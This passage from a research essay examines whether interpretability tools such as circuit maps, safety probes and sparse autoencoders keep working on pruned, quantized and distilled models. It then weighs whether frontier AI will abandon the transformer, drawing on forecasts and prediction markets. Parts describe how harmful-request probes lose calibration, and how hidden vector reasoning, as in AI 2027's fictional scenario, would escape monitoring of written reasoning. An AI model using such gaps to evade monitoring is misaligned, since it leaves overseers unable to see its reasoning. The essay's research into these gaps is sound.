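| 50% of heads removed | No name-copying heads left | 45.7% | 41.2 |
| 30% of MLP neurons removed | All 26 heads | 17.7% | 74.6 |

In the last version every head was intact, but the heads that copy a name to the output attended to the wrong name. One of them gave 60% of its attention to the repeated name and 12% to the correct one. The heads still copied names, but pruning had corrupted the information they depended on from the MLPs. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the loss of the largest neurons, but the procedure they describe removes the smallest, so the exact cause is uncertain.

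They argue that perplexity can miss such damage, because another version with a much less distorted circuit had a perplexity of 140. Still, an engineer would almost certainly notice a rise in perplexity from 11.5 to 74.6. They did not retrain the model after pruning, although developers often do so to recover performance. The experiment does show that finding all of a circuit's heads in a pruned model is no evidence that the circuit still works.

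### Damage that the rest of the network hides

A compressed model can give the same answers because other components have made up for a damaged circuit. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this on the same task. They switched off heads that copy the correct name and calculated

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the support for the correct name that the damaged heads no longer provide, and $H$ is how much the output's preference for that name falls. The other terms measure repair by heads that normally suppress the correct name and now suppress it less ($R$), by all other heads and MLPs ($B$), and by the final normalisation ($N$).

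In Pythia-410M, a loss of 0.5 in $D$ caused about 0.55 of repair, so the output favored the right name slightly more than before. In Pythia-12B, trained on the same data, 0.38 of the 0.5 loss reached the output. One reason is that the small model normally suppresses the correct name much more strongly, so there is more suppression to remove when the copying heads fail.

Quantization triggered the same repair. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings, the heads lost 1.70 of their contribution but the output fell by only 0.54. Larger models again repaired less, so a developer who tests compression on a small model could be too optimistic about a large one. These experiments compressed only attention heads and left the MLPs at full precision. Ordinary quantization also rounds the parts that do the repair, so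 the amount of repair in a deployed model could differ.

Pythia-410M gives nearly the same answers after compression, but a different mix of components produces them. Other components compensate for the quantized attention heads, so a circuit map of the original model would overstate how much those heads contribute in the compressed one.

### Distilled students

Ordinary distillation trains a student to match the teacher's outputs without constraining how it computes them. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a training objective that aligns the student's components with the corresponding components of a teacher's circuit. The resulting students used mechanisms closer to the teacher's and outperformed students trained on outputs alone. Circuit findings may therefore carry over only when the student is trained to preserve the circuit. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) studies how ordinary distillation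 reorganises a student's internals, and *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) examines the representations of students trained to reason.

The best-known distilled reasoning models are existing Qwen and Llama base models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Each distilled model therefore gets its initial weights from a base model and its fine-tuning text from a separate teacher model.

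*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that base-model probes stayed accurate on successors including these students. Across four base-student pairs, the AUROC of a probe that detects harmful requests changed by between −0.011 and +0.010, although the direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 30–35°. The base-model probe kept 88–98% of the separation that the student's own probe achieves, more than the 82–86% expected if the rotation had simply turned the two groups away from the probe. This suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores.

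The probe's threshold transferred less well. At the default setting, the probe flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the base models and 38–68% in the students. AUROC can hide such a shift because it depends only on the order of the scores.

None of this shows that a tool built on the teacher works on the student. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a mixture-of-experts model and these students are dense, so the distillation crosses architectures. But the probes were built on dense models with the same architecture as the students. A probe built on DeepSeek-R1 would need a map between the two models to work on a student, as it would for any unrelated model.

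Distillation can also replace attention entirely. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) trains a simpler linear attention to imitate the teacher's attention, then uses the result to initialize a Mamba student and continues training. If the student also keeps the teacher's other layers, its residual stream starts in roughly the teacher's coordinates, so a probe or steering vector might work unchanged. Tools for individual attention heads would have to be rebuilt. Testing the same probe after each stage would show how much of the transfer comes from the shared starting point and how much survives training, which is a cleaner experiment than comparing a transformer with an unrelated Mamba model.

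In vision, *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) distilled convolutional networks and vision transformers into compact students of both kinds, in 12 combinations. Grad-CAM heat maps covered the objects better in most of the students, although finer-grained maps did not always improve. Grad-CAM still worked after distillation across architectures, but better coverage does not establish that a student bases its predictions on the same image features as its teacher.

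### When there is no full-precision original

Some developers now train or release models in low precision, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking. Outside researchers may then have only the compressed model to study, so the question of whether findings transfer to it from a full-precision version does not arise.

When a model is trained and released in low precision, researchers have the advantage of building their tools on the weights that users run. They can convert the weights to a 16-bit format for standard analysis software without changing the rounded values. Such a model may also tolerate low precision better than one rounded after training, because its training could adapt to the rounding. The survival rates that Duan measured are therefore a poor guide to how well a sparse autoencoder would work on it.

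### Checking a tool on the served version

Before relying on a tool, a developer can test it on the exact version of the model that will be deployed. Most of the quantization results above come from models with rounded weights but 16-bit activations, and a deployed model may round both.

1. **Compare activations.** Run the same texts through both versions and record the activations $h$ and $\hat{h}$ that the tool reads. The relative change $\|\hat{h} - h\|/\|h\|$ shows how far the model has moved overall, and $w^\top(\hat{h} - h)$ shows how far a probe's score has moved. The second matters more, because a large change may lie in directions the probe ignores. For sparse autoencoders, check each feature that the application uses, since the average can hide its loss. With a student of another width, this step requires a map between the models.
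2. **Rerun the causal test.** Repeat the patching, ablation or steering experiment that supported the original finding, with a random direction of the same length as a control. Measure both the component's own contribution and the final output, because repair elsewhere can hide a damaged circuit.
3. **Recalibrate thresholds.** Score fresh labelled examples on the served version and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. The examples should resemble real traffic. In the study of distilled models, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe requests in one data set caught only 19–34% in another, even on the original base models.

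If the first step shows little change and the second fails, refitting a probe will not make the finding hold, and the researcher has to study the served model from scratch.

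## Will frontier AI leave the transformer before transformative AI?

The importance of whether tools transfer to other architectures depends on which architecture the most powerful future systems use. *Transformative AI* usually means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Whether developers will have left the transformer by then depends on when transformative AI arrives and on how broadly one defines "transformer".

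### What would count as leaving?

It is hard to say whether GLM-5.3-Flash, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, still counts as a transformer. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with four residual streams. Of its 45 layers, 34 use Kimi Delta Attention, a linear attention related to Gated DeltaNet, and the other 11 use compressed attention with an indexer. No layer uses the full attention of the 2017 transformer.

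Prediction markets need rules for classifying hybrid models. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the question *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention does more than half of the mixing of information between tokens, measured by parameters. Linear attention counts as attention, but state-space layers such as Mamba do not. In doubtful cases, the developer's description decides. Another Manifold question, on whether transformers will lose their dominance by the end of 2027, does not count a switch to hybrids as a loss of dominance.

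| Definition of a transformer | GLM-5.3-Flash | Nemotron 3 Ultra (48 Mamba-2 layers, 12 attention layers) | xLSTM 7B (no attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Hybrids with transformer components count | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most mixing layers use ordinary softmax attention | No | No | No |

The first definition separates Mamba-2 and Kimi Delta Attention, even though they work in much the same way. Both store values under keys in a fixed-size matrix, but only Kimi Delta Attention has "attention" in its name.

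None of these definitions includes the residual stream, which much of the toolkit depends on. DeepSeek V4 has attention in every layer and would count as a transformer under the first two definitions, but it has four residual streams, so there is no obvious place to apply the logit lens.

### What is known about current models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the architecture of their flagship models. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That statement is compatible with a short loop and does not cover attention or residual streams. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

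Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* classifies 101 such models. Twenty-two of them have recurrent or linear-attention layers, and only xLSTM 7B has no self-attention. But only three still use the original multi-head attention as their main mechanism, and one of those is GPT-2.

More recent releases are in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which has 29 entries dated from 10 September to 23 November 2026:

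| Feature | Entries, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| At least some attention layers | 29 |
| Mixture of experts | 24 |
| Attention that selects tokens or blocks with an indexer or similar mechanism | 10 |
| Recurrent or linear-attention layers | 6 |
| Several residual streams, or attention over earlier layers | 6 |
| Looped layers | 3 |

Only two of the 29 models are dense and have no recurrent layers, convolutions or loops. Researchers developed most interpretability and steering tools on models of this kind, which are now rare among new open models. The gallery is one person's selection and includes several versions of the same model. It shows what developers are trying, which may differ from what people use most.

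The changes have also reached very large models. Kimi K3, which Kimi describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, combines linear attention with Attention Residuals. Its successor from November 2026 uses sparse attention in place of the remaining full-attention layers. Meta's 816-billion-parameter model from October 2026 is more conventional, with ordinary attention in 16 layers and attention over a limited window in the other 46.

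### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax provides the best-documented case of a return to the transformer. Its model MiniMax-Text-01 combined linear and full attention and did as well as full attention on the benchmarks of the time. MiniMax (2025) explained that at a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that connects several facts. The engineers devised a smaller test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but they didn't know whether the test predicted performance in still larger models. They chose full attention for all 62 layers of M2, released in October 2025.

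Software was another reason. Linear attention should need less computation than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but existing implementations left much of the chips' computing power unused. Linear attention was also more sensitive to low numerical precision, and MiniMax still had to work out how to reuse stored computation when many requests begin with the same text. Full attention has had years of such engineering. MiniMax expected these problems to be solvable, so full attention's software advantage may shrink.

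In another experiment directly relevant to interpretability, MiniMax continued training an existing model with some of its attention limited to a nearby window. Performance fell as texts grew longer. According to MiniMax's analysis, retrieval heads and induction heads had formed early in pretraining, and the later training could hardly change them. Engineers could look for these heads and leave them with full attention, but MiniMax considered finding them all nearly impossible. Zhang and Chen later repaired a MiniCPM model using full attention in only three heads, which suggests that the search can be easier.

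*Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), by Scholak, whose team builds hybrids, argues that MiniMax's account did not declare the end of efficient attention, as many readers had thought. MiniMax's later models support him. M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, and its successor, released in October, uses it in all 60. MiniMax's return to full attention lasted about eight months, but the company did not go back to linear attention.

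Moonshot reached the opposite conclusion about linear attention in the same month as MiniMax's account. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You et al., 2025) reported that a hybrid design had outperformed full attention in fair comparisons for the first time, on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Moonshot was testing its own design, but it then used that design in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which would be an expensive mistake if the result were wrong.

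Together, the two companies provide good evidence that large models still need some attention that can look up exact tokens, but much weaker evidence that every layer needs it.

### What could push developers further

Full attention takes a lot of memory on long texts. At 524,288 tokens, the figures in Raschka's gallery imply about 104 gigabytes of stored keys and values for a 33-billion-parameter model with full attention in all 52 layers. NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter hybrid of October 2026 needs about 4 gigabytes, plus a small fixed state. This gives developers a strong incentive to move away from full attention, but they can get most of the saving without giving up attention altogether. DeepSeek V4-Flash has no recurrent layers and needs only about 3.4 gigabytes for its compressed long-range cache.

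Dubach argues in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that the transformer's worst properties are structural, citing a proof that the compute needed for exact attention grows at least quadratically with input length. That bound doesn't rule out approximations that need less compute, such as sparse attention. Claims to have gone much further call for caution. The start-up Subquadratic said that it had removed the quadratic growth entirely. According to Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?*, an outside evaluation found near-perfect retrieval at 12 million tokens, but the company later conceded that it had not trained its model from scratch. A former OpenAI researcher thought the model was almost certainly an existing open model fine-tuned to use sparse attention.

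Another reason for developers to change the architecture is to let models do some of their reasoning without writing it out. On 23 November 2026, Z.ai presented GLM-5.4, a flagship model with about 750 billion parameters. It runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, which raises the number of layer executions per token by 36%, to 106. Z.ai reports that the model needs 10–14% fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks, and Inc. Russia attributes the saving to computation moving from the written reasoning into the repeated layers. The next model is supposed to be much larger and also deeper.

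The finding that pretrained looped models do little hidden reasoning may not apply to GLM-5.4, which is over 200 times the size of the largest such model in the studies described earlier. Nobody outside Z.ai can check yet. iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026) reports that the company had published neither the weights nor full benchmark tables. It also reports that Z.ai converted an existing model because, by the company's account, looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary transformers for the same computation.

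Smaller companies are trying designs that depart further from the transformer. BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway, reasons in vectors and has only 150 million parameters. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that it scored almost 30% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. A small OpenAI model scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost, and many models score far better. The result is evidence that BDH-CQ is efficient on one kind of puzzle, but it is little evidence of whether the design would work at the frontier.

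Text diffusion changes the order in which a model writes, but the network can still be a transformer, as it is in DiffusionGemma. Even so, diffusion is often listed as an alternative to the transformer, and The Sequence's *Beyond Transformer* names Gemini Diffusion and Mercury among the leading models.

The same distinction applies to Yann LeCun's case for *world models*, which learn to predict how a situation will develop and what an action would do to it. LeCun holds that scaling language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, presents his view alongside Ilya Sutskever's claim that AI has returned to an age of research. If LeCun is right, the training objective and the data would change, but the architecture might not. I-JEPA, an image encoder from LeCun's former group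 at Meta, is a vision transformer.

Leading laboratories are investing in the search for a successor to the transformer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he would bet that an architecture exists that improves on transformers as much as they improved on recurrent networks. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI, as the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported in *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). Jerry Tworek, once one of OpenAI's strongest believers in reinforcement learning, no longer thinks it has brought the field to AGI. He is one of two former model leads now working on next-generation architectures, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). These moves show that well-informed people think new architectures are worth trying, but not that anyone has found a successor.

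AI systems that do part of AI research could also propose and test designs faster than people. MiniMax's experience suggests a limit to this speedup, because the flaw in its hybrid appeared only at a larger scale, and harder tasks needed far more computation to give a clear signal. Automated researchers would still have to run those large experiments unless they found better ways to predict the results from small ones.

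### One break or many small changes?

In mid-2023, Gwern concluded that none of the many proposed variants had replaced the standard dense transformer in more than a few niches. Since then, developers have replaced it one part at a time. Mixtral brought mixture-of-experts layers to a popular open model in December 2023, and DeepSeek introduced compressed keys and values in 2024 and an indexer in September 2025. In 2026, large open models added linear attention and parallel residual streams, and GLM-5.4 added a loop. Raschka similarly considers most of Kimi K3's new components more efficient versions of existing ones, with the exception of Attention Residuals.

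One cause of this gradual pattern is that pretraining is expensive, and a developer who changes only one part of an architecture can often reuse a trained model. GLM-5.4 started from GLM-5, and the sparse version of Kimi K3 started from K3. A completely new architecture would have to be good enough to justify throwing away the existing weights.

The developers are also moving in different directions. GLM-5.3-Flash introduced linear attention, but GLM-5.4, released three months later, does not have it. Going by Raschka's description, GLM-5.4 also lacks GLM-5.3-Flash's four streams. MiniMax went from linear to full to sparse attention in under two years.

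Small changes can still add up to a large one. A Manifold question, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, required a successor to be at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks. Comparing each model only with the one before it will never reveal such a difference. Compared with the 2017 transformer, however, GLM-5.3-Flash moves information between tokens differently, replaces the MLP and uses a different residual path. It keeps the tokens and the stack of layers that write to a shared state. Most people would still call it a modified transformer, but a few more changes of this size would make that label hard to defend.

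### Bets and forecasts

The best-known bet on the transformer's future is between researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that follows the bet, the probability that he wins rose from 56% in August 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

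Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (will_aldred and elifland, 2024) covers the same date, and its forecast rose from 72% in October 2024 to 98% in November 2025. The wide gap between the Metaculus and Manifold forecasts of nearly the same event suggests that they deserve little weight. Metaculus had only 19 forecasters, and Manifold traders may disagree about what "Transformer-like" means. One commenter there asked what would happen with hybrids such as Jamba.

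As of late November 2026, Frankle looks very likely to win. Every recent model in Raschka's gallery has attention layers, and no closed developer has announced a flagship without them. Rush's best hope is a narrow reading of "Transformer-like" that excludes hybrids, or an unexpected disclosure.

For later dates, the answers vary with the wording:

- Manifold gives a 15% chance that transformers lose their dominance across most of AI by the end of 2027, with hybrids counted as transformers.
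- In September 2025, Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* gave 63% that this model would have a transformer-like architecture.
- In August 2025, Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* gave 46% to a meaningfully different architecture that clearly improves on earlier models. Text diffusion counts there, and mixture of experts does not.
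- The market on the first AGI gives 51% that it will be a transformer.

Several of these markets have only a few traders, so the wording of the questions is more informative than the probabilities. The chance of a change looks much smaller where hybrids count as transformers than where text diffusion counts as a departure from the transformer.

### How timelines change the answer

Suppose the chance of a decisive break, meaning a frontier architecture as different from the transformer as the transformer was from recurrent networks, is the same every year. If that chance is $p$, the chance of at least one break within $T$ years is

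$$1 - (1-p)^T.$$

With $p = 5\%$, this is about 10% over two years and 71% over 24. The 5% is an assumption for illustration, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. The last column gives the chance that nine years would pass without a break, as they have since 2017.

| Assumed chance per year | Break by 2028 | Break by 2050 | No break in nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 21% | 91% |
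| 5% | 10% | 71% | 63% |
| 20% | 36% | 99.5% | 13% |

The record since 2017 makes an annual chance of a break from the transformer as high as 20% unlikely, but it is consistent with both 1% and 5%. A break within two years is improbable at either rate, but over 24 years it is unlikely at 1% and likely at 5%.

Published timelines span most of this range. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. If the chance of a break from the transformer is 5% a year, the chance of one before then is about 66%. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published a scenario at the short end, AI 2027, in April 2025. In it, AI systems overtake human researchers during 2027.

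Someone unsure when transformative AI will arrive should average the probabilities for each timeline, not the dates. If it is equally likely to be two or 24 years away, the chance that frontier AI leaves the transformer first is about 40%. Using the average of 13 years would give 49%, which is too high because later years add less to the total probability, as the switch may already have happened.

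The calculation's weakest assumption is that the chance of a break is the same every year. If transformative AI comes soon, it will probably be because research has sped up, and faster research would also find new architectures sooner. In AI 2027, a fictional company's model starts passing long vectors instead of words between its reasoning steps a few months before AI overtakes the company's researchers. Two years of such research could carry as much risk of a break as many years at the ordinary pace, so the 10% is probably too low if transformative AI comes that soon.

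The calculation would also miss the change in AI 2027, because adding a vector memory to a transformer is not a decisive break by any of the definitions above. For people who rely on reading a model's written reasoning, that change would matter far more than replacing most attention layers with Mamba-2. On short timelines, a transformer modified in this way is a more likely problem for the tools than a complete replacement.
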